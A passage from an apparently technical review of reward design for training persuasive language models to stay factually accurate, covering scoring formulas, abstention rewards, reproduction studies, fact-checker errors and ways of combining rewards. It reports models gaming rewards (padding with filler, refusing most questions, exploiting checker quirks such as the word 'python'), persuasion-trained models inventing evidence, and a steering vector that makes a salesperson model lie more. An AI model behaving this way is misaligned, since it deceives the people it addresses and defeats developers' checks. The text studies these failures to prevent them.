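F1 at K would reward a model for adding claims that are probably false. Below the target, another claim raises the expected score whenever its probability of being true, $p$, exceeds $t/(n+K)$, which is half the current score. For message X, that threshold is 40% with a target of 10 and about 27% with a target of 20. A high target suits an encyclopaedic answer, where leaving things out is a fault, but it would be a poor choice for a persuasive model, which already has a reason to add claims.

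The all-or-nothing rule rewards a message only if every claim in it is true, so adding a claim can only lower the chance of a reward. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, a three-claim message passes 86% of the time and a ten-claim message 60%. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trains with this rule and penalizes drift from the original model to keep that model's correct answers likely. *Enhancing Reliability* also uses the rule but subtracts penalties for format and information density. The rule gives a cleaner signal than the fraction of claims that are true, but it is harsh, because a message with one wrong date gets the same score as one with ten invented surveys.

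*Learning to Reason for Factuality* combines several terms. Its reward for an answer in the required format is

$$\frac{t}{n+1} + \lambda \log(1+t) + \mu\, w$$

where $w$ is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than a reference answer and 0 otherwise. A malformed answer scores −1. Each term after the first answers a trick that the training had taught the model. Precision alone made answers much shorter. With a reward for detail as well, a model asked who Leon Wildes was called him an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and went on to list a large number of correct facts about immigration law. The comparison with a reference answer is there to make such digressions unprofitable. With these terms in place, the trained model's precision was 23.1 points higher on average across six sets of questions, and its answers contained 23% more true claims.

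The choice of formula would also matter for real persuaders. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Under other prompts it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. If we round these counts to 25 and 10, the fact-heavy conversation has 15.5 true and 9.5 false claims, and the sparser one has 7.8 true and 2.2 false. The sparser conversation has higher precision. True minus false gives 6.0 for the fact-heavy conversation and 5.6 for the sparser one, but doubling the penalty for false claims changes these scores to −3.5 and 3.4. F1 at 20 is higher for the fact-heavy conversation, at 0.69 against 0.52. A developer who wants to discourage the fact-heavy style has to make the penalty for a false claim larger than the reward for a true one.

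All these formulas score individual claims. Wei and colleagues, who ran the Old Bailey experiments, instead penalized their models for using strategies such as inventing evidence.

### Paying a model to admit that it doesn't know

For questions with a single correct answer, a reward can treat "I don't know" as a separate outcome. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The usual two-way reward gives −1 to everything except a correct answer. If a group of sampled answers contains only abstentions and errors, GRPO then gives them all the same credit, and the model never learns that abstaining is better than guessing. Under the three-way reward, an abstention gets positive credit in that group, but negative credit in a group where most of the other answers are correct.

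If abstaining earns a reward of $a$, answering has a higher expected reward only when the model's probability $p$ of being correct satisfies $p - (1-p) > a$, or $p > (1+a)/2$. The table lists this threshold with the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, when the model could consult retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
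|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (two-way reward) | 0% | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

The model behaved roughly as the arithmetic predicts. Moving from the two-way reward to a neutral one halved the wrong answers and lowered the share of correct ones by 3.7 points. Moving on to +0.5 lowered correct answers by another 6 points and wrong answers by fewer than 4. Wei, Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to the model recognising what it doesn't know, not to excessive caution. The evidence for this is good on questions that hardly any method could answer, where the trained model abstained 84.5% of the time, but weaker elsewhere. Without retrieved documents, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B went from answering 22.7% of questions correctly to 18.6% after training, averaged over four benchmarks, so some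 of its abstentions replaced correct answers.

A persuader abstains by leaving a claim out. If each true claim in a message earns +1, each false claim earns −1, and each omitted claim earns 0, the total is the number of true claims minus the number of false ones. The TruthRL scheme applied claim by claim is therefore the formula above with $\lambda = 1$. But a persuader gives up more by omitting a claim than a question-answering model does by abstaining, because it loses any effect the claim would have had on the audience as well as the chance of +1.

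### Filler, brevity and format

The published gains from factuality training have not held up well. Amatya and colleagues retrained five methods, first as close to the original setups as they could and then all on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same tests. None of the five reproduced in full. (They use the name FactGRPO for the method of *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.)

| Method | What the reward pays for | Published result | Reproduction |
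|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Higher factual precision, in fixed pairs | Biography score 5.6 points above the standard pipeline | 2.6 points above |
| FactAlign | F1 at 100 above the model's own average | +24.8 points | −2.6 when retrained without part of the data; +2.7 for the released model |
| KnowRL | Correct answer +2, refusal +1, wrong answer −1, plus format and fact terms | Accuracy on attempted questions from 1.9% to 4.6% | From 2.0% to 5.7%, with 93% of questions refused |
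| FactGRPO | The combined formula above | Biography precision from 25.9% to 47.1% | From 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH | Correct short answers and suitable refusals | +1.2 points of precision | +0.3 points |

The comparison on one shared model gave these results. Precision is an average over answers, and the TruthfulQA column shows accuracy on 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

| Model | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only | TruthfulQA accuracy |
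|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 17.0% |

FAITH has the best precision because its answers are so short. Its supervised stage trained it to copy the short reference answers to quiz questions, and its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. On general instructions, its precision was 10% when answers without claims counted as zero and 78% when Amatya and colleagues left those answers out. It therefore looked like the worst or the best model depending on how answers without claims were scored.

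KnowRL shows the same retreat in the form of refusals. Its correctness term averages $3p-1$ for an attempt, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct, and 1 for a refusal, so refusing scores higher whenever $p$ is below two-thirds. Four of the five training runs ended with the model refusing at least 96% of questions. The run that followed the published recipe, including its preliminary supervised stage, avoided this. The released model, however, attempted only 35 of 500 questions. It answered 2 correctly, down from 9 before training, but its measured accuracy rose to 5.7% because the score leaves out refusals.

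FactGRPO's reward also favors filler, meaning true but irrelevant claims. A model asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil type. The factual term of the reward gave this response 0.93. That example comes from a run without the relevance term, but in the full version that term adds at most 0.1, far too little to outweigh a page of filler. The reward rose with the number of filler claims. However, the experiment doesn't show that training increased filler. It appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the bottom of the range for models that answered at length (36% to 46%).

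Rewards for format distorted the results too. Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every method's reward. FactGRPO's reward scored FactGRPO's own answers highest only because every other model failed its format check, and FLAME's reward scored the untrained model above FLAME.

These results are small-scale, and they are stronger evidence against some methods than others. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, adjusting only a small add-on to the model's parameters in the shared comparison. FactGRPO received about a tenth of the training used in its published version, so its flat result is weak evidence about how the method performs with full training. Failures that follow from a formula, such as the two-thirds rule for refusals, don't depend on scale in the same way.

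When the model is also trained to persuade, some of these tricks would lower its persuasion reward. A three-word reply or a list of unrelated facts is unlikely to change anyone's mind about school taxes, but a moving story with few checkable claims might.

### How far to trust the checker

Hackenburg and colleagues compared their checker with two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages by GPT-4o. Its accuracy ratings correlated with the human ones at $r = 0.84$, and its claim counts at $r = 0.87$. These correlations are good for comparing groups of conversations but less reassuring for a training signal. A checker that rated every message 15 points too high could still reach 0.84, because a correlation only shows whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. The researchers also chose messages spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, which tends to raise the correlation.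 Telling good messages from slightly worse ones is harder in ordinary conversations, where 81% of claims passed.

Amatya and colleagues tested VeriScore on individual claims. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims and agreed on only 78%. VeriScore matched their verdict on 84% of the claims they agreed on. Among these, about 97% of the claims VeriScore accepted were supported, but so were about 35% of those it rejected. A model trained against this checker would be penalized for some true statements, probably the less documented ones, and might learn to stick to facts that are easy to look up.

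Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of what such errors do to reinforcement learning, most of them in mathematics and code. If a checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, at random, the average difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer shrinks by the factor

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A checker that accepts 10% of false claims and rejects 20% of true ones has $J = 0.7$. Errors at these rates mostly slow learning. In one experiment, reversing the verdict on 40% of the questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%, although another model collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were reversed.

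Errors that the model can trigger on purpose are much more damaging. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic, the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". In another, after training against a language model as judge, 94% of answers read "Thought Process:", a phrase the judge approved. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the error rate matters less than whether the model can find and repeat the error.

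Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found a milder outcome in a realistic case. Small coding models trained against a weak set of tests collected 8.4 points of undeserved reward, and close to half of the wrongly rewarded programs in the main experiment were real bugs. Yet these models scored only 0.2 points lower on new tasks than models trained against stricter tests. The weak tests let existing mistakes through but did not teach the models to make more of them, since the same wrong programs already appeared in samples from the untrained models and their share of the reward did not grow over 400 steps.

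It is unknown which of these patterns a persuader would follow. Unlike Zhang's models, it would have a reason to look for false claims that are convincing and that the checker accepts, because it is rewarded for persuasion. Gupta and Joshi also describe a checker that had no reference answers and caught 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% once the model writing them had become stronger. Hackenburg and colleagues validated their fact-checker on messages from an untrained model. That test may therefore overstate how well the checker would work late in persuasion training. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* trained with its fast version of VeriScore and evaluated with the original. This gives some protection against a model that has only learned the quirks of one version, but not against errors both versions share.

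*FARCA* (2026), a method for question answering, weights each claim's score by its reliability before averaging, so doubtful verdicts count for less. A model may then learn to make doubtful claims, because they carry little penalty.

This matters in politics because many of the claims worth arguing about have no settled verdict. Whether ending the VAT break would raise a billion pounds a year depends on how many parents would leave private schools, and competent economists can disagree about that. A checker may find one think tank that supports the figure and another that disputes it. The annotators who audited VeriScore labelled such cases "cannot tell from evidence", and the audit counted them as unsupported, the same as false claims. Under that rule, a model would be penalized for citing a respectable forecast. If the developer leaves disputed claims out of the score, the model can assert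 them with full confidence and no penalty. Partial credit, as on the 0–100 scale, is a compromise, but the checker still has to decide how disputed a claim is. A better rule might reward the model for saying who made the forecast and that others reject it, since a checker can verify both statements, though this wording would probably persuade fewer people.

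## Combining the two rewards: weighted sums, constraints and adjustable models

GRPO needs a single reward for each message, so a developer with separate rewards for persuasion and factuality must combine them. The simplest way is to add them with a fixed weight. A developer can also set a minimum level of accuracy and let training find the weight that enforces it, or build a model whose balance between the two rewards can be adjusted after training. Published persuasion experiments that combine rewards have mostly used fixed weights or something close to them.

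Suppose a model can write in three styles. Each style earns a persuasion reward $P$ and a factuality reward $F$, both between 0 and 1.

| Style | $P$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| A: many striking claims, most of them false | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| B: mostly sourced claims | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| C: only claims that nobody disputes | 0.30 | 1.00 |

No style dominates another, so the outcome of training depends on how the developer combines the two columns.

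### Adding the rewards with a fixed weight

A weighted sum trains the model to maximise

$$P + \lambda F$$

The simulated receiver supplies $P$, the fact-checker supplies $F$, and GRPO compares the totals. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much persuasion one unit of accuracy can offset. Moving from A to B lowers persuasion by 0.26 and raises accuracy by 0.55, which increases the total when $\lambda$ is above 0.26/0.55, or about 0.47. Moving from B to C lowers persuasion by 0.30 and raises accuracy by only 0.05, which increases the total when $\lambda$ is above 6. So A scores best below 0.47, B between 0.47 and 6, and C above 6.

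A developer who tries weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 will see no change in the best style. At 0.5 the best style switches from A to B, which raises accuracy from 0.40 to 0.95, and increasing the weight to 5 changes nothing further. The threshold also depends on the rewards. If a new simulated receiver finds style A slightly more convincing, at 0.90 instead of 0.86, the threshold rises to about 0.55. Style A is then best at a weight of 0.5, so accuracy falls to 0.40 even though $\lambda$ hasn't changed.

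A weight also means little without the scales of the rewards. Suppose that GRPO compares four messages whose belief shifts run from 0.10 to 0.16, while their factual precision is either 0.5 or 1. The developer sets $\lambda = 1$, meaning to treat the two rewards equally. The common form of GRPO divides each message's credit by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

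The table compares the credit from the plain sum with the credit from applying this formula to each reward separately and then adding the results.

| Message | Belief shift | Precision | Credit from the plain sum | Credit from separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | +0.91 | −0.34 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.5 | −1.08 | −1.45 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1.0 | +1.08 | +1.45 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.5 | −0.91 | +0.34 |

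Under the plain sum, accuracy almost entirely determines the combined reward, because precision varies about eleven times as much as the belief shift. Normalising each reward separately puts them on the same scale, and training then favours message 4, the most persuasive but half false, over message 1, which is fully accurate. Neither column is the right choice in general. The developer has to know how the formula trades accuracy against persuasion, and can't tell from $\lambda = 1$ alone.

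*GDPO* (2026) introduces separate normalisation and shows that GRPO on summed rewards can give identical credit to quite different combinations of rewards. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) makes a similar change for image classification, because a reward for correct format can reach its maximum early and then dominate the total. For a persuader, the drawback is that separate normalisation can magnify noise in the accuracy reward. If four messages have precisions of 0.97, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.98, a difference that a noisy checker could easily produce by chance, they get accuracy credits as large as if their precisions were 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1.

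Normalising a sum of rewards can also magnify small differences when the rewards conflict. If two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, their sum has a variance of $2 + 2\rho$. When $\rho$ is close to $-1$, the sum is nearly constant, and normalising divides it by a very small standard deviation. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts the normalisation for rewards that rise together or trade off.

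Rewards also improve at different speeds. *SAW* (2026) trained a model to use software tools with equal weights and found that the reward for correctness levelled off quickly while the reward for format kept changing, so it varies the weights by stage of training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) similarly shifts weight towards the rewards that still have room to improve. This makes sense when the rewards are compatible, since a model that has learned a format tends to keep it. It looks riskier for persuasion, because a model stays accurate partly due to the penalty for false claims. If the training scheme treats accuracy as finished and lowers its weight, the persuasion reward could bring those claims back. No experiment on persuasion has tested this.

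The persuasion reward can involve its own scaling choices. *ToMAP* (2025) rescales the receiver's change in agreement to between −1 and 1, adjusting for how hard it is to raise agreement that is already high. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* uses three separate signals from the simulated listener at each turn. A developer who added accuracy to that reward would have to balance four terms, and any change to the persuasion terms would alter the effective penalty for a false claim.

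### Fixed weights in persuasion training

Wei and colleagues used a fixed weight in the simulated trials, subtracting a set amount from the prosecutor's reward for each misaligned strategy. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combines a deception penalty with the reward for succeeding at a task. The penalty grows as the listener's beliefs move away from the truth, so it can catch a misleading omission that a claim-by-claim checker would miss.

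In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write search advertisements for the Chinese search company Baidu. They first framed the task as maximising the conversion rate, the share of people shown an advertisement who click and go on to do what the advertiser wants, while keeping quality and diversity above set thresholds. They judged this hard to solve directly, so they "softened" the thresholds into terms of a single reward. They then added the terms one at a time and compared the models after 150 training steps. A trained predictor estimated the conversion rate, and the quality score covered factual correctness, relevance and the risk of breaking advertising rules.

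| Rewards in training | Predicted conversion (%) | Correctness, relevance and risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128 | 0.881 |
| + conversion | 0.450 | 0.658 |
| + diversity of wording | 0.320 | 0.621 |
| + correctness, relevance and risk | 0.184 | 0.935 |
| Same rewards, some of them charged to individual words | 0.203 | 0.939 |

The conversion reward more than tripled predicted conversion but cut the quality score by about a quarter. Adding a quality reward restored the score but cut predicted conversion by over 40%. The model trained with all the rewards still beat the starting model on both measures, so the starting model was not on the frontier. The quality score also covers relevance and legal risk, so the table doesn't show how much of the loss came from accuracy. Wang and colleagues say the quality reward slowed the rise in conversion, so longer training might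 have narrowed the gap.

The last row shows a way to target a penalty more precisely. Ordinary GRPO gives every word in a message the same credit, so a penalty for a single banned word makes the whole message less likely. Wang and colleagues applied penalties for risky words and overused phrases to the words that triggered them, and all four of their measures rose slightly. They kept the correctness reward at the level of the whole message because they saw no reliable way to divide it. A persuader's fact-checker, which extracts individual claims, might be able to apply a penalty to the sentence that contains a false claim.

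Multiplying the rewards is an alternative to adding them. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, trained a model for Fliggy, Alibaba's travel agency, to persuade hotel managers to change their prices. A preference model supplies the main reward $R$. A language model acting as judge, together with fixed rules about prices, format and banned terms, supplies an auxiliary score $E$, limited to between −100 and 100. The total is

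$$R_{\text{total}} = R\left(1 \pm \frac{E}{100}\right)$$

with a plus sign when $R$ is positive and a minus sign when it is negative, so a good auxiliary score always helps. This stops the auxiliary score from swamping the main one, but it also limits the punishment. A reply with $R = 2$ and $E = -50$ gets 1.0, and a reply with $R = 0.8$ and $E = 20$ gets 0.96, so the reply that broke the rules still wins. Even the worst possible auxiliary score only reduces a positive reward to zero.

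In a live test on 9,653 customer conversations, the share of price requests that ended in agreement rose from 19.32% with the company's older dialogue system to 25.26% with Zeng and colleagues' model. The result shows that a firm can deploy a persuasive model with rules built into its reward. The test didn't include the same model trained without the auxiliary scores, so it doesn't measure how much the rules reduce persuasion. The rules cover prices and wording, but not whether general claims are true.

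### A floor on accuracy

With a fixed weight, the developer picks $\lambda$ and finds out afterwards how accurate the model is. Constrained training reverses this. The developer picks a minimum accuracy $F_0$ and maximises persuasion subject to it:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[P] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[F] \ge F_0$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's way of writing and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over its messages. The usual method, named after the mathematician Lagrange, turns the floor into a term with an adjustable weight, called a multiplier. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets out a general version for language models. With one reward to maximise and one floor, it becomes

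$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[P + \lambda (F - F_0)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The last term is a drift penalty. It grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Training alternates between improving the model for the current $\lambda$ and updating $\lambda$ according to how far the average accuracy $\bar F$ of the latest messages falls short:

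$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta (F_0 - \bar F)\right)$$

The multiplier rises while accuracy is below the floor, falls when accuracy is above it, and never goes below zero. The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the multiplier moves.

Suppose the floor is 0.70, $\eta$ is 0.1, and the model always adopts the style with the highest total. It starts with $\lambda = 0$ and writes in style A. Accuracy is 0.30 below the floor, so each update adds 0.03 to $\lambda$. After 16 updates $\lambda$ is 0.48, just above the threshold, and the model switches to B. Accuracy is now 0.25 above the floor, so $\lambda$ drops to 0.455 and the model switches back to A. It keeps switching between the two and uses A in about 45% of the rounds. Average accuracy over the rounds is 0.70 and average persuasion is 0.72, but at any one moment the model writes in either A or B. If training ends while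 the model is using A, its accuracy is 0.40.

Real training moves the model gradually, which makes the swings less abrupt but doesn't necessarily remove them. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* modifies the updates so that it can prove convergence for the final model (the "last iterate"), not only for the average over training.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implements this with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. For each batch of messages, the program updates the multiplier $\lambda$, subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from each message's reward, and makes one PPO update to the model. It also caps $\lambda$, because if the model could not reach the floor, $\lambda$ would otherwise keep rising until the persuasion reward hardly counted. If the cap is too low, though, the penalty is too weak to enforce the floor. In the example, a cap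 of 0.4 would leave the model writing in style A permanently. The experiment traded helpfulness against harmfulness in a model with 70 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than current commercial models.

A constraint can apply to the average message or to every message, and this choice matters as much as the constraint's level. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) starts from a limit on the cost of a model's outputs and notes that many earlier methods relax it to a limit on the expected cost. For persuasion, the relaxed version is a floor on average accuracy, which the model can meet by mixing styles. With an average floor of 0.70, 45% of readers could receive a message whose claims are mostly false, and the accuracy of other people's messages doesn't help them. A floor of 0.70 on every message rules out style A, so the model writes in style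 B, with a persuasion of 0.60 instead of 0.72.

A floor on every message is harder to train. The obvious method gives a message its persuasion reward if it passes and zero if it fails. If each message has a 5% chance of passing and GRPO compares eight at a time, all eight fail in about two thirds of the groups. The model learns nothing from those groups, because all their messages get the same reward. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes this weakness in models trained to reason briefly. Length penalties could make their answers suddenly become very short and much less accurate. A persuader could similarly collapse into messages with hardly any claims.

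Checker errors also matter more when the accuracy floor applies to each message than when it applies to an average. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 20% of true claims, at random. A message with ten true claims would clear a floor of 0.70 about 88% of the time, but a message with three would need all three accepted and would pass only 51% of the time, so short honest messages would fail more often than long ones. Averaging over thousands of messages removes almost all of this randomness, but not the checker's bias against true claims.

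No one seems to have used constrained training for persuasion yet. Wei and colleagues define aligned persuasion as maximising the belief shift while keeping an alignment score above a set level, and Wang and colleagues write their advertising problem with a constraint. But both groups trained with fixed terms in the reward, so neither could guarantee a level of accuracy in advance.

### Styles that no weight selects

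Now suppose style B is worse than before, with a persuasion of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.70. Neither A nor C dominates it, still. But B beats A only if $\lambda$ is above 1.03 and beats C only if $\lambda$ is below 0.83, so no weight selects it. A model that chose between A and C at random for each message, with equal probability, would average 0.58 on persuasion and 0.70 on accuracy, making it more persuasive than B and equally accurate on average.

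Much of the literature on multiple objectives describes this as a failure of weighted sums. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, states that they can find only the solutions on the convex part of a frontier, the part that bulges outwards. The usual remedy is Tchebycheff scalarisation, which scores a result by its worst shortfall from an ideal. If $P^*$ and $F^*$ are the best values available on each measure, training minimises

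$$\max\left(w_P (P^* - P),\; w_F (F^* - F)\right)$$

where $w_P$ and $w_F$ are weights. In the example the ideals are 0.86 and 1.00. With equal weights, A has a worst shortfall of 0.60, C of 0.56 and B of only 0.31, so B wins. The maximum makes the function kinked, which slows training, and the developer must estimate the ideals. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark outside language modelling, got its most robust results on strongly inward-curving frontiers from a smoothed version with running estimates of the ideals.

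The added complexity helps only if the objectives conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) used the Tchebycheff formula to improve the software that surrounds a language model when it works as an agent. On one of its coding benchmarks, one version of that software was best on both objectives, so the frontier was a single point.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) gives a reason to think weighted sums are better than their reputation, because it shows that every efficient policy is the best one for some choice of weights. The paper studies agents that choose actions at random, with fixed probabilities in each situation, and proves that the set of average results they can achieve is convex. This means that if two results are achievable, so is every result on the straight line between them. For a single message, an agent can achieve those results by tossing a weighted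 coin to choose between two policies. Convexity is less obvious for a long interaction, because these agents cannot toss a coin at the start and remember the outcome, and researchers had long believed that the set was not convex.

In the example, the weaker style B was never on the frontier of average results, because the coin toss beats it. A developer who cares only about averages therefore loses nothing when a weighted sum does not select B. The omission does matter to a developer who wants every message to be reasonably accurate, because the coin toss produces style A half the time. An accuracy floor of 0.70 on each message excludes A and leaves B as the most persuasive style. Tchebycheff scoring also ranks B first when applied to each message, but it ranks the coin toss first when applied to the averages, where the coin toss's worst shortfall is 0.30 and B's is 0.31.

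Lu and colleagues also explain the jumps. In their setting, almost every choice of weights leads to a corner of the achievable set. Mixtures along an edge are best only at the exact weight where its two corners tie, and at that weight they all score the same, so the algorithm could return any of them. In the original example, an average accuracy of 0.70 requires $\lambda$ to equal exactly 26/55, and even then the algorithm might return a different mixture. Lu and colleagues add a strongly concave term to the reward, which in effect gives the agent a small bonus for spreading out its choices, so that small changes in the weights produce small changes in behaviour.

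The drift penalty has a similar effect on language models. For a fixed multiplier, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows that the best policy is the starting model tilted towards messages with a high net reward. In the notation used here,

$$\pi_\lambda(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{P(y) + \lambda F(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

for each message $y$. The table applies this to the original three styles with $\beta = 0.1$.

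| Starting shares (A, B, C) | $\lambda$ | Final shares (A, B, C) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0.30 | 71%, 27%, 2% | 0.56 |
| Equal thirds | 0.47 | 49%, 48%, 3% | 0.68 |
| Equal thirds | 0.65 | 26%, 69%, 5% | 0.81 |
| 60%, 1%, 39% | 0.65 | 86%, 4%, 10% | 0.48 |

The first three rows show a smooth change where the undamped model would jump at 0.47. In the last row, style B has the highest total of the three styles, but the trained model uses it in only 4% of messages because the starting model rarely writes in that style and the penalty keeps the trained model close to it. This result is far from the frontier between persuasion and accuracy, because training now balances those two goals against staying close to the starting model. The developer could lower $\beta$, but training would still sample too few messages in style B for GRPO to reinforce it quickly.

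The convexity theorem has other limits in practice. It describes the best policy for each weight when there are finitely many situations and actions, whereas training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps and stops when the budget runs out. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, aim for Pareto stationarity, a weaker goal that is realistic for such systems. At a Pareto-stationary point, no small change to the parameters improves every reward at once, though a larger change may lead to a much better model.

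The theorem is also about averages of the measured rewards, and accuracy isn't always an average over messages. Suppose style A makes 10 claims per message, 4 of them true, and style C makes 2, both true. An even mix of the two has a precision of 0.70 when averaged over messages, but 0.50 (6 out of 12) when pooled over claims. With pooled precision, the frontier bends inwards even though the model randomises. The persuasion reward has a similar weakness, since a frontier that is convex for a simulated juror could have a different shape for people.

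### Models with an adjustable balance

Each training run with a weighted sum produces one model for one value of $\lambda$. A developer may not know the right value in advance, or may want a different value for a charity appeal than for health advice. Adjustable methods produce either a family of models with different trade-offs or a single model whose trade-off can be changed after training.

*Rewarded soups* (2023) builds the family by averaging parameters. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the model on persuasion alone and another on accuracy alone, then combines their parameters $\theta_P$ and $\theta_F$:

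$$\theta_\mu = (1 - \mu)\,\theta_P + \mu\,\theta_F$$

Varying $\mu$ from 0 to 1 traces a curve of models between the two. This takes one training run per reward, so two here, and each further point on the curve takes only parameter averaging and testing. The method relies on the two copies staying similar enough that the models between them still work. Alternating between the two models' messages would give a straight line between the endpoints, but averaging their parameters may give a curve above or below that line.

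The two copies trained on a single reward look like unpromising endpoints for persuasion. Training for persuasion alone produced models that invented evidence, and some models trained only for accuracy stopped answering. Neither reward alone would have steered its copy toward style B, which persuades with true claims, and blending the two copies is not guaranteed to produce it.

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) introduced multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which trains a separate model for each set of weights but avoids reinforcement learning. It needs pairs of messages in which an audience preferred one to the other, which simulated voters like those of El and Zou could supply. The idea follows from the tilt formula. If the trained model is the starting model tilted by $P + \lambda F$, then for any two messages the difference in persuasion must be

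$$\Delta P = \beta\, \Delta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \lambda\, \Delta F$$

where $\Delta$ means the value for the preferred message minus the value for the other. Training raises this quantity for every pair. Suppose that an audience preferred the invented survey about private schools to the published estimate. The survey has $F = 0$ and the estimate $F = 1$, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the last term contributes +0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model could make the survey seven times less likely relative to the estimate, and $\Delta P$ would still be about 0.3. The accuracy term accounts for the audience's preference, so the model doesn't have to imitate it. Ten points on the frontier need ten training runs, each cheaper and more stable than reinforcement learning, though with the usual drawback of pairs collected in advance.

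A preference-conditioned model takes the weights as an input. During training, the program draws a value of $\lambda$ for each prompt, gives both to the model, and scores the messages with that value. All the messages that GRPO compares in one group must share the same $\lambda$, because otherwise the credit would reflect the weights instead of the writing. Training takes a single run, which has to be longer because the model is learning many behaviours at once, and the user can then move along the frontier by changing $\lambda$. The jumps cause trouble here too, since in the example the model would have to learn a sudden switch at 0.47, and it may blur the switch or ignore $\lambda$ altogether. *GraphAllocBench* tests such models on problems without language, and Lu and colleagues trained theirs on simulated robots.

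Equal changes in $\lambda$ or $\mu$ don't produce equal steps along the frontier, so a developer who wants to plot it has to choose the settings carefully. *SURF* (2026) studies how to do this. An adjustable persuader can also be set to be less accurate. A developer who doesn't want users to choose style A would have to limit the range of the input, but if the model is made by averaging parameters, users with access to both copies can get around that limit.

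Rewarded soups and MODPO were responses to differences in what people want from a model, not to the conflict between persuasion and truth, and none of the persuasion experiments described so far used them or put the weights into the prompt. The nearest equivalent controls a finished model. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, took 200 pairs of prompts that differed in whether they led Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie, and compared the model's internal activity on each pair. The differences gave a direction associated with lying, $v$. While the model writes, a program can add a multiple of it to the activity $h$ in the model's middle layers:

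$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda v$$

Here a positive $\lambda$ makes lying more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, without retraining. Huan and colleagues had the model play a salesperson in multi-turn conversations. They report that dishonesty could help it sell, and that controlling the direction improved the frontier between honesty and sales.

This takes little compute and allows continuous adjustment, but it adjusts a tendency to lie, which is narrower than factual accuracy. A direction learned from deliberate lies might not remove fabrications that the model represents as true, like some of those in the simulated trials.

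## What happened when persuasion training penalised false claims

Wei and colleagues found that outcome-only training multiplied fabrications, so they looked for ways to train a prosecutor to persuade the juror without fabricating. They tested three remedies on the same Old Bailey trials: giving the model rules and clean examples before training, penalising misconduct during training, and teaching the model to recognise invented evidence. Only the penalty had a lasting effect. It cut misconduct by more than half, but the resulting prosecutors were much less persuasive than those trained on the outcome alone.

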